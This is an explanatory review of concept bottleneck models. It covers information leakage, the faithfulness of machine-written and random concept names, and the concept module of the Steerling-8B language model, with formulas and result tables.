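The penalty worked well on the artificial shapes but removed very little of the extra information on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is still difficult on varied images. They don't regard the lower accuracy as a failure, since the network has stopped using information not covered by its concepts' names.

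The result for shapes with low γ is a little suspicious. The measured surplus was only 2.5%, but the network identified every shape, and the listed concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy. The measure tested for the colours of the floor and walls, so it probably missed leaked information about the shape itself.

The penalty also made corrections more reliable. In ordinary soft bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Corrections helped most in minimal networks with a low or medium γ, especially when only some concepts were corrected.

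### Leakage about the answer and about other concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of surplus. *Concept-task leakage* is extra information about the answer. For concept *i*, its score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(Y;\hat{C}_i) - I(Y;C_i)\}}{H(Y)}$$

In the wing-bar example this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible score. *Inter-concept leakage* is extra information that concept values carry about each other:

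$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; r(\hat{C}_i, \hat{C}_j) - r(C_i, C_j)\}, \qquad r(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

Here *r* is the mutual information of two variables, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The subtraction matters because true concepts can be related too. Birds with webbed feet often have flat bills, so a value for webbed feet leaks information about bill shape only if it predicts bill shape better than the true concept would. Inter-concept leakage can compensate when the network detects one concept poorly. But a person who corrects the value for webbed feet may also erase information about the bill.

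Ordinary accuracy figures can miss a serious leak. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of coloured shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers entered the true concept values, the first network did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. Both leakage scores were higher for the second network. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concept-task score and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values interfered with learning the task.

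Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. A network recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't record. Training may therefore hide that information in the value for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who corrects that value would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

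More elaborate concept representations leave more room for surplus. A *concept embedding model*, a design from 2022, represents each concept with two lists of numbers computed from the image, one for "present" ($v^+$) and one for "absent" ($v^-$). It mixes them according to the concept's probability *p*, and the head receives the mixture:

$$v = p\,v^+ + (1 - p)\,v^-$$

A person corrects the concept by setting *p* to 1 or 0. But $v^+$ still comes from the image, so the $v^+$ for wing bars can differ between species A and B even when *p* is exactly 1. The model can therefore respond well to corrections and still leak heavily. Parisini and colleagues warn against treating good results after correction as evidence that such a model doesn't leak.

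Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs on their fictional robots, using the concept list that lacked some foot shapes. Each design's scores come from one training run.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
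| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The probabilistic design, which represents each concept as a range of likely values, leaked the most. The energy-based design appears to leak almost nothing, but only because it predicts the robot's type from the image, not from its concepts, until someone corrects a concept. There is therefore little reason to expect its concept values to carry extra information about the answer. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to make the prediction.

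Skirzyński and colleagues also tested this more directly by replacing each network's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the answer to any concept question, so accuracy should fall only if the network was using the decimals. The ordinary bottleneck lost no accuracy when its concepts were accurately labelled. When the concepts were proposed by a language model and labelled automatically, it lost 7.8 points on the robots whose predictions were replaced, exactly as much as when the replacements were the true labels.

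The same problem can be severe on real photographs. In one run with 25 bird species, the accuracy of a network with automatically labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced all its predicted concepts with the true ones. The accuracy of a network trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that useful networks often need leakage, which most of this literature treats as a defect to remove. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property a task will require. If a list of animal features lacks scales, for example, a network limited to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles. Networks built on automatically generated lists still tend to be less accurate than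 ordinary ones.

The input *X* then contains information about the answer *Y* that the concepts *C* don't, so I(Y;X | C) is greater than zero. A head that receives only pure concepts cannot get this information. We can either give it to the head another way or accept a less accurate network, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people would accept the lower accuracy.

He therefore proposes to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part that a correction overwrites, $\bar{C}_i$, and a remainder, $R_i$. Leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders together to contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack:

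$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

*Localisation* requires that a concept's whole contribution to the answer be in the part that a correction overwrites. If the remainder also held information about wing bars, a correction would leave that old information in place.

To encourage both, he adds a loss that penalises wrong answers when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. He hypothesises that the simplest solution to learn is then to use the supplied concepts and reserve the remainder for what they lack. Adding this loss to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10%.

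His main test used birds with only 22 labelled concepts. A *hybrid* bottleneck, which added 500 unlabelled variables to the 22 concepts, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with minimal leakage. The hybrid detected the concepts almost as well as the independent bottleneck, and correcting its concept predictions improved its answers further.

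Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two heads used the concepts. For each species, he listed the five variables with the largest weights in each network. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 variables, about as many as two runs of the independently trained network shared (4.45). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.01. He asks why anyone should call one network interpretable and the other not, and complains that many critics of leakage never define interpretability precisely enough to test their claim. He adds that even a partial explanation is useful, and that human experts often give partial explanations.

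### What critics could answer

In a hard bottleneck without a bypass, the concept values completely determine the prediction, however poor it is. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete, but this seems to confuse the network's prediction with the right answer. The concepts almost completely explain the 47.6% network's predictions, but only partly explain the more accurate predictions of the 73.3% network. A birdwatcher would probably prefer the more accurate network, while an auditor who needs to rule out the influence of a patient's gender has good reason to prefer the one whose predictions are more fully explained.

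Comparing the five largest weights also shows little about coverage, because hundreds of smaller weights can add up. The gap of almost 26 points between the networks suggests that the unlabelled variables decide many of the hybrid's answers. An explanation that listed only the top concepts would leave out what those variables contribute.

It also matters where the extra information is stored. If it is encoded in the decimals of the "wing bars" value, the label is misleading. If it is in a separate variable marked as unlabelled, as in Steerling-8B, the reader at least knows that something else contributed. The two sides disagree less on this than their papers' titles suggest, since Almudévar and colleagues also propose a separate variable for the missing information as future work. The difficulty is keeping that information separate from the named concepts, which the extra variable in the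 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues failed to do.

Correcting a concept by hand can also cause errors, even with a separate channel. Suppose an encoder always gets wing bars wrong in shadow, and an unlabelled variable records the shadow. The head can learn to reverse the wing-bar value whenever that variable indicates shadow, and so predict the right species. If a person then corrects the wing-bar value, the head reverses the correct value and predicts the wrong species.

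*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already cautioned in his earlier paper that the two conditions alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on how the head uses its inputs.

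The additional loss he proposed applies only when every concept is correct, but people rarely check them all. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid bottlenecks on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With his loss, correcting all 50 no longer did harm on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose at some point above its level before any corrections.

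They then added a penalty for each correction that increases the loss. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy remained at about 78%. Both increases are small, and the percentages count an order as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly. But the results are averages over many birds, so they don't show how much a correction can worsen the network's prediction for a particular bird.

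## Would meaningless concept names work just as well?

Meaningless names would often work just as well if accuracy is the only test. A head with access to hundreds of concept values can usually recover the answer from them, whatever the concepts are called. This matters most for newer bottlenecks in which machines write the concept list and label the images, because accuracy has been the main evidence that those concepts are any good.

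### Lists that machines write and score

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) set a pattern that many later systems follow. They started with a trained image network and kept it fixed. For each category in the task, they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for the most important features for recognising it, things commonly seen around it, and the broader kinds of thing it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers included flippers and a diving tank. The researchers then deleted concept names that were long, nearly duplicated others, or were too close to the category itself, since "a cat" can't explain why a picture shows a cat.

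CLIP, another OpenAI model, replaced the human annotators. It converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists, so the similarity between the lists for a photograph and the phrase "a long tail" can serve as a concept score. Oikarinen and colleagues trained each neuron in the bottleneck so that its activations rose and fell with CLIP's scores for one phrase. Conformity here means agreement with CLIP rather than with a person, and they dropped neurons that matched too poorly.

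On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, this bottleneck was right 71.95% of the time, compared with 76.13% for the original network. GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, so Oikarinen and colleagues also generated a second list of concepts. It had 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy was almost the same, at 71.89%. But the two bottleneck networks could explain the same picture with different concepts, and they gave different weights to concepts they shared.

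They present this as a sign of robustness, which is fair as far as accuracy goes. The two explanations needn't contradict each other, since one picture can have several correct descriptions. But the accuracy figures give no reason to prefer one list to the other.

Better evidence for the names comes from a study that showed crowdworkers the ten pictures that most strongly activated a neuron. In 76.4% of ratings, they agreed that the neuron's name fitted, compared with 65.2% when a program had named the neurons of an ordinary network after training. The names are therefore not arbitrary, at least for the strongest activations. The study didn't test what lower activations encode, and the head uses those too.

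### Random sums in place of concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used random "concepts" with no intended meaning. Each was a randomly weighted sum of a trained network's activations, and they trained only a linear head on these sums. On four image datasets, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as they added more random sums. Bottlenecks with concepts from the usual sources, including GPT-3, did only slightly better than the same number of random sums.

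A small invented example shows why. Suppose the original classifier scores a species as 5*a* − 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are two activations. We replace them with two arbitrary mixtures and call these "webbed feet" and "red crown":

$$c_1 = 0.6a + 0.8b, \qquad c_2 = 0.8a - 0.6b$$

Solving for the original *a* and *b* gives *a* = 0.6*c*₁ + 0.8*c*₂ and *b* = 0.8*c*₁ − 0.6*c*₂, so the old score equals 1.4*c*₁ + 5.2*c*₂. A linear head with weights 1.4 and 5.2 makes the same predictions as before, and its explanation would mostly credit the red crown.

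Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these don't all vary independently. Suppose a list of activations *a* varies along only *m* independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix *U*. If *P* holds the random weights, the concept values are *c* = *Pa*, and

$$a = U(PU)^{+}c$$

The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here undoes the multiplication by *PU*. It does so with probability 1 if there are at least *m* random sums. Combining this step with the original classifier's weights still gives a weighted sum of the concept values, so the head can learn it through ordinary training.

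Actual activations fit this picture only approximately. For activations on a curved surface, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a theorem that the number of sums needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of activations. They also checked the mechanism directly by training a decoder to reconstruct the activations from the random sums, and its error fell as the number of sums grew. This is an extreme case of the leakage described in the previous section, because the concept values together carry nearly everything the network computed.

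### "Bird pizza"

Random sums work only when there are many of them, but in a second test, one or two meaningless concepts per decision were enough. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with VLG-CBM, a 2024 design. A language model proposes concepts for each bird species, and Grounding DINO, a program that finds whatever matches a phrase, looks for them in the photographs.

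The researchers replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random English word, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to accept the phrase in at least some pictures. The resulting network used an average of about 1.5 concepts per decision and was nearly as accurate as the network without a bottleneck, which identified 76.7% of the birds.

The annotation step caused the problem. To save computation, VLG-CBM assigns concepts to species and searches for each concept only in photographs of its own species. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to the Savannah sparrow, every photograph with that label shows a Savannah sparrow. An encoder that learns to predict the label therefore learns to recognise the species, which leaves almost none of the classification to the head.

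When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names. When each decision used few concepts, real names now did slightly better than random ones.

### How good are the machine's labels?

Even a sensible name is of little use if its labels are wrong. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) kept the human-made concept lists of three datasets and used machines only for the labelling. The table compares the machine labels with the human ones, in per cent. Precision is the share of the machine's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real occurrences that the machine found.

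| Labeller | Simple shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The worst labels were for computer-drawn shapes in plain colours, which are the easiest pictures for a person to label. Debole and colleagues suspect that such images differ too much from the models' training data. In the experiments of De Santis and colleagues, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed with human labels of birds 69% of the time when it saw 25 photographs at once and 74% when it saw one at a time. Labelling ImageNet one photograph at a time would have cost $9,250 instead of $370. The human bird labels are themselves noisy, and newer models may do better.

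A network can do well on its task even when its concept labels are poor. On the shapes, Debole and colleagues found that a label-free bottleneck scored 0.96 out of 1 on the task, close to the 0.99 of one trained on human labels. But its concepts scored 0.31, compared with 0.99. The concept score is meant to measure how often pictures with a concept rank above those without it, so guessing should give 0.5. An average of 0.31 is therefore strange, and the large gap between the two networks is better evidence than the 0.31 itself.

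Whether wrong labels spoil a concept depends on the kind of mistake. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for a linear encoder, training on machine labels $\tilde c$ gives the same concept as training on true labels *c* if the errors are unrelated to every activation $a_j$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a_j\big] = 0$$

Random labelling errors satisfy this condition and cancel out. But if a labeller marks "boat" wherever there is water, the errors correlate with the activations for water, and the encoder learns to detect water under the name "boat".

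They tested this on drawings of single objects in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture. Because the classes follow a known rule, they could replace the trained head with one that applies the rule to the concept values. With 25% random noise added to the true labels, the rule still gave the right class 98% of the time. With CLIP's labels it was right 54% of the time, and with Grounding DINO's 4%, barely better than guessing. The trained heads scored 99 to 100% in all three cases, so they must have relied on something other than the concepts' stated meanings. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, so these drawings are an unusually hard test for it.

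### Fewer concepts and blind labels

One reply is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a decision. A head that uses five values can't reconstruct hundreds of activations, and a person can read the whole explanation. Without a limit, the ImageNet bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues reached 74.09% accuracy, but in the example they show, the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision.

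De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average this count over images and classes. In one photograph of a great grey shrike, "black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64 to the score, and the next four contributed 1.75, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.23. The first three make up 94% of the total, so it takes four to reach 95%.

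The limit on concepts substantially lowers accuracy for some designs. At an average of five concepts, the label-free bottleneck's accuracy on ImageNet was only 62.2%. The limit also doesn't help when the labels already contain the answer, as "bird pizza" showed with its 1.5 concepts. Preventing that leak requires annotation done without knowledge of the class.

Even together, the two measures are incomplete. In the bird experiments, real names in the best design clearly beat random words at three to five concepts per decision, but random words did about as well from about ten concepts upwards. Random words also did far better than chance throughout, probably because a labeller's response to a meaningless phrase still depends on how the picture looks, so the labels carry some visual information.

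### Naming concepts after the network has learned them

A list written in advance can include things that the pictures don't show. De Santis and colleagues found that the language-model concepts for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) therefore found the concepts first and named them afterwards. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on CLIP's activations. This small network rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, and many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing, such as sleeping animals. They then named each direction after the closest of 20,000 common English words.

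This ensures that the bottleneck contains only patterns the network can detect. But the concepts are now named after they are found, so replacing "asleep" with "pizza" would not change any prediction. The name is again a post hoc explanation, and only a separate test can support it. In a user study, Rao and colleagues found that their directions had more consistent meanings than CLIP's neurons, though consistency fell where the closest word was a poor match.

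Poor matches can produce absurd explanations. For the shrike photograph, De Santis and colleagues show one from this method that lists "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", along with the wrong species. The example comes from a competing paper, and the method did not learn its directions specifically from bird photographs.

Their own method uses the concept names in training. They run a sparse autoencoder on the network that already performs the task, and GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each direction after seeing ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. They treat the name as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 pictures for each concept, and they train a new bottleneck on those labels, so a bad name can now reduce accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an average of five concepts per decision.

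| Bottleneck | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues: list first, CLIP scores | 58.1 | 62.2 |
| VLG-CBM with blind labels | 69.1 | too costly to run |
| Rao and colleagues: names last (larger CLIP model) | 48.1 | 60.2 |
| De Santis and colleagues: names last, then new labels | 73.7 | 72.2 |

The last design loses only three or four points. Its concepts also predicted GPT-4.1's labels for new pictures well, which shows that the labels are consistent and learnable but doesn't show that they are right. As the researchers acknowledge, the step from picture to concept is still a black box, and a concept may depend on something that tends to appear alongside the thing it names.

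Nobody can check the names of thousands of concepts, so Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, shrink the list before naming anything. They compare the bottleneck with an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", and find the pictures on which the two differ most. From the parts of those pictures that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, they add the concept that best reduces the difference. On five of six image datasets, the resulting bottleneck used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear head on the full set, with accuracy close to the teacher's.

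The head can also stop early. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a difficult picture of a polar bear. For skin lesions, which were harder, the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy.

A short list of concepts makes it practical to name each one thoroughly. A program can edit a picture, for instance by changing an object's colour but not its shape, and check whether the concept's value changes. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to review the names, and they leave a systematic test of the program's proposals to future work. They also warn that their selection method favours agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce that shortcut.

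## Can a large language model be trained to match thousands of concept labels?

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model, to predict 33,732 concept labels while it learned to write, about 300 times as many as the 112 in the bird experiments. The labels clearly shaped the model, but it is hard to tell how much of each prediction they account for, because the published figure combines their contribution with that of three times as many variables that had no label during training.

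### Earlier attempts

Concept whitening, the 2020 method that turns a hidden layer's axes towards labelled concepts, was an early way to match labels inside a network. If *z* is the layer's activation and μ is its average over many inputs, the module computes

$$z' = Q^\top W (z - \mu)$$

Here *W* removes the correlations and *Q* is the rotation. Most training steps improve the classification, but an occasional step adjusts only *Q* to bring the axes closer to their concepts. A rotation loses no information, so later layers can still use everything they used before. But a layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 such axes, and many useful concepts, such as "football" and "sports", are correlated.

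*Text Bottleneck Models*, an early design for text, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label each text and then trained a linear predictor on the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids querying GPT-4 for each text, so its method can handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Instead, a small model scores how well each concept name fits a text, much as CLIP did for pictures, and the bottleneck learns to reproduce these scores. The resulting model's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks.

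Generating text is harder because no short list of concepts determines the next word, so the version that generates text also has unlabelled neurons. If these also encoded the topic, turning down a "sport" neuron would have little effect, so training penalises the unlabelled neurons when a classifier can recover the concepts from them. The labelled neurons could then detect a concept and steer the text towards it. However, the concepts were broad categories, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles, and Madsen and colleagues consider this set far too narrow for a general language model.

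*Concept bottleneck generative models*, also from 2024, divides the representation in a similar way. One part holds labelled concepts, and an unlabelled part holds everything else needed to generate the output. An extra loss pushes the two parts to be perpendicular, so they encode different things. Steerling-8B applies this division to a much longer list of concepts.

### Atlas, the source of the labels

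Steerling-8B was trained on more than a trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). No existing concept list covered that much varied text, so Madsen and colleagues built a system, Atlas, to write a list and apply it to the text.

They sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, most around 150 to 256 tokens long. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion weights, tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

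A program then grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Mistral scored how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000. Mistral then wrote a label and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left roughly 33,600 concepts. The researchers added short fixed lists of tones, demographic references and categories relevant to AI alignment, which brought the total to 33,732.

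Tagging the whole training text this way would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the chunks and used it to label about 11 billion. Its labels record only which concepts a chunk contains, so a missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that the annotator missed it.

The quality of the labels fell at each step. Mistral rated them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's labels for new chunks 2.94. Steerling-8B trained on labels from the annotator, so a typical label names a concept that is moderately present at best. The researchers counted a rating of 2 as a success because they wanted to miss as few concepts as possible.

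Mistral also judged tags and names it had written itself. On small matched samples, human raters broadly agreed with its ratings and were about 0.4 points more generous, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What the human study tested

A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most characteristic of its chunks, ranked by

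$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "offside" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

Nine people saw only these word lists. They wrote a name for each and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and judged the words to be noise in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

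Atlas therefore names word lists at least as well as people do, although the study covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. The study concerns the training text, and the names existed before the model did. It shows that the cards are sensible descriptions of groups of text, but not whether the variables in Steerling-8B contain what the cards describe.

### A sum that is always exact

Most language models learn to predict the next token. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to restore blanked-out tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and the model fills in the tokens it is most confident about first.

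For each position, the model's 32 layers produce a *hidden state* *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies *h* by a list of weights $W_y$ to get the score of each possible token *y*. Steerling-8B has a *concept module* between these two steps. A small network computes an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept, and each concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers, $K_i$, called its embedding. A second small network does the same for 101,196 unlabelled variables, with activations $u_j$ and embeddings $U_j$. Madsen and colleagues call these "unknown concepts". The module adds up both groups and computes what is left over:

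$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

The leftover ε is the *residual*. The module passes on the sum of all three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h$$

The result is the original hidden state. Multiplying each part by $W_y$ splits the token's score into three terms that add up exactly.

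Suppose that for the word "goal" the labelled concepts contribute 1.2, the unlabelled variables 2.9 and the residual 0.6, for a score of 4.7. The score would stay the same if we shuffled the concept names at random, or even if we replaced the embeddings with random numbers. If the labelled term then became −7.0, the residual would grow to 8.8 and the sum would still be 4.7. The residual is defined to make the sum exact, so an exact sum is not evidence that the labels are right.

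In an earlier description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the model passed on only $\hat k + \hat u$ and discarded the rest of *h*, so the prediction had to use what the two groups of variables could rebuild. Adding the residual restores a direct route from *h* to the prediction. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which diagrams the architecture, notes that training signals can flow from the output straight back to the first input.

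Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it made a smaller model less accurate. They trained two versions of this smaller model, which had about 1.5 billion weights, and tested them on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the sensible ending to a passage from four options. The version with a residual scored about 36% and the version without it about 31%. Random guessing would score 25%.

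The identity also affects how an edit works. Suppose the concept "sports" supplies 0.5 of the 1.2. Setting it to zero lowers the score from 4.7 to 4.2 if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputed the residual after the edit, the residual would rise from 0.6 to 1.1 and cancel the change. With the residual held fixed, the explanation correctly predicts the effect on the score, so a person can control the output by editing the concept variables. Without an edit, though, we could delete the concept module, send *h* straight to the last step, and get the same text.

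### How training makes the parts matter

Any meaning in the three parts has to come from training, which combines four losses with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{reconstruction}} + L_{\text{independence}}$$

The *language loss* penalises wrong guesses for the blanked-out tokens.

The *concept loss* compares the labelled activations with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole chunk without marking which tokens express the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the blanked-out tokens:

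$$p = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With three such tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One strongly active token is enough to satisfy the label. The published formula also penalises activation wherever a label is missing, even though the annotator may just have overlooked the concept.

The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled variables to supply whatever the true labels leave out:

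$$L_{\text{reconstruction}} = \big\|\hat u - (h - \hat k_{\text{true}})\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat k_{\text{true}}$ is the sum of the embeddings of the concepts Atlas assigned to the chunk. The loss can be low even if the labels capture little of *h* and the unlabelled variables supply nearly all of it.

The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts. Madsen and colleagues argue that correlation is the right thing to measure because the score is a plain sum, so the contributions of correlated parts would overlap. But two uncorrelated variables can still share information, which was also a weakness of whitening. For example, if a labelled value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and an unlabelled value is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second.

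During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the network for the unlabelled variables, so neither moves information into the labelled concepts. The language loss could, but its value doesn't depend on the embeddings when $\bar h = h$. Two training techniques make $\bar h$ differ from $h$.

*Residual dropout* randomly removes part of the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% later. If it removed the whole residual in the "goal" example, the score would fall from 4.7 to 4.1. The model can avoid such decreases by moving useful information out of the residual, but moving it to unlabelled variables works as well as moving it to labelled ones.

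*Teacher forcing* replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. At the start of training this happens every time, later about half the time, and by the end never. The purpose is to limit leakage, because the language loss cannot hide extra information in activations that come from the labels. The effect on the sum depends on the order of the steps. If the residual keeps its value from before the swap, then

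$$\bar h = h + (\hat k_{\text{true}} - \hat k)$$

and errors in the predicted concepts change the model's output. If the program recomputes the residual after the swap, it cancels the difference and $\bar h = h$ again. The published formulas are compatible with either order. Training also sometimes replaces the unlabelled part with its ideal value, $h - \hat k_{\text{true}}$. When both swaps happen together, the two parts add up to *h* on their own.

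Teacher forcing clearly affected how well the embeddings matched their concepts. In a test on the smaller model, Madsen and colleagues either kept it at one half or let it fall to zero early. They then used Mistral to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each embedding favours match the concept's name. The average was about 3.7 when teacher forcing stayed at one half and 2.6 when it fell to zero, while language ability was the same. The algebra was exact in both cases, so the difference in ratings is evidence that training can give the embeddings some of their intended meaning.

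Once the model is in use, there is no dropout and there are no true labels to swap in, so the three parts again add up to exactly *h*. The final model uses only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled variables at each position. This shortens the explanation, and the residual includes whatever the omitted concepts and variables would have contributed.

### What the labels cost

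Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, on fixed budgets of computation, and fitted curves to the results. They conclude that the module causes a small performance penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The curves for small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was quite good, given that training Steerling-8B took about 250 times the largest of those budgets.

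The module's effect on loss at large scale is less certain than this suggests. The concept list has a fixed size, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts small models with the module at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper. The fit also implies that diffusion models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it, 1.94 compared with 2.66. That would be surprising, and the 1.94 estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 0.1 to 2.5. More direct evidence comes from Ismail and colleagues, who compared matched pairs of models at three sizes and found only small gaps in average accuracy on five tests.

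The 8-billion-weight model has no matching version without the module, so the full-size comparison is with other developers' models. The table gives average percentage scores for the basic models and for versions trained to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Basic version, 7 tests | Instruction version, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
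| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The basic version of Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the average of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The instruction version scores about 26% below. LLaDA, the most similar model because it also works by diffusion, is 10 points ahead in one column and 21 in the other.

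The labels are not the only possible cause of these gaps. Madsen and colleagues trace some early weaknesses to other choices, such as blanking out too much text late in training and including too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, which they call mid-training, partly corrected these weaknesses. The models used for comparison are also all old by late 2026 standards, so the table shows that a labelled model can be useful, but not that it could match the best current models.

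### How much of a prediction do the labels carry?

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability. For concept loss and independence loss, lower is better. For the other two, higher is better.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
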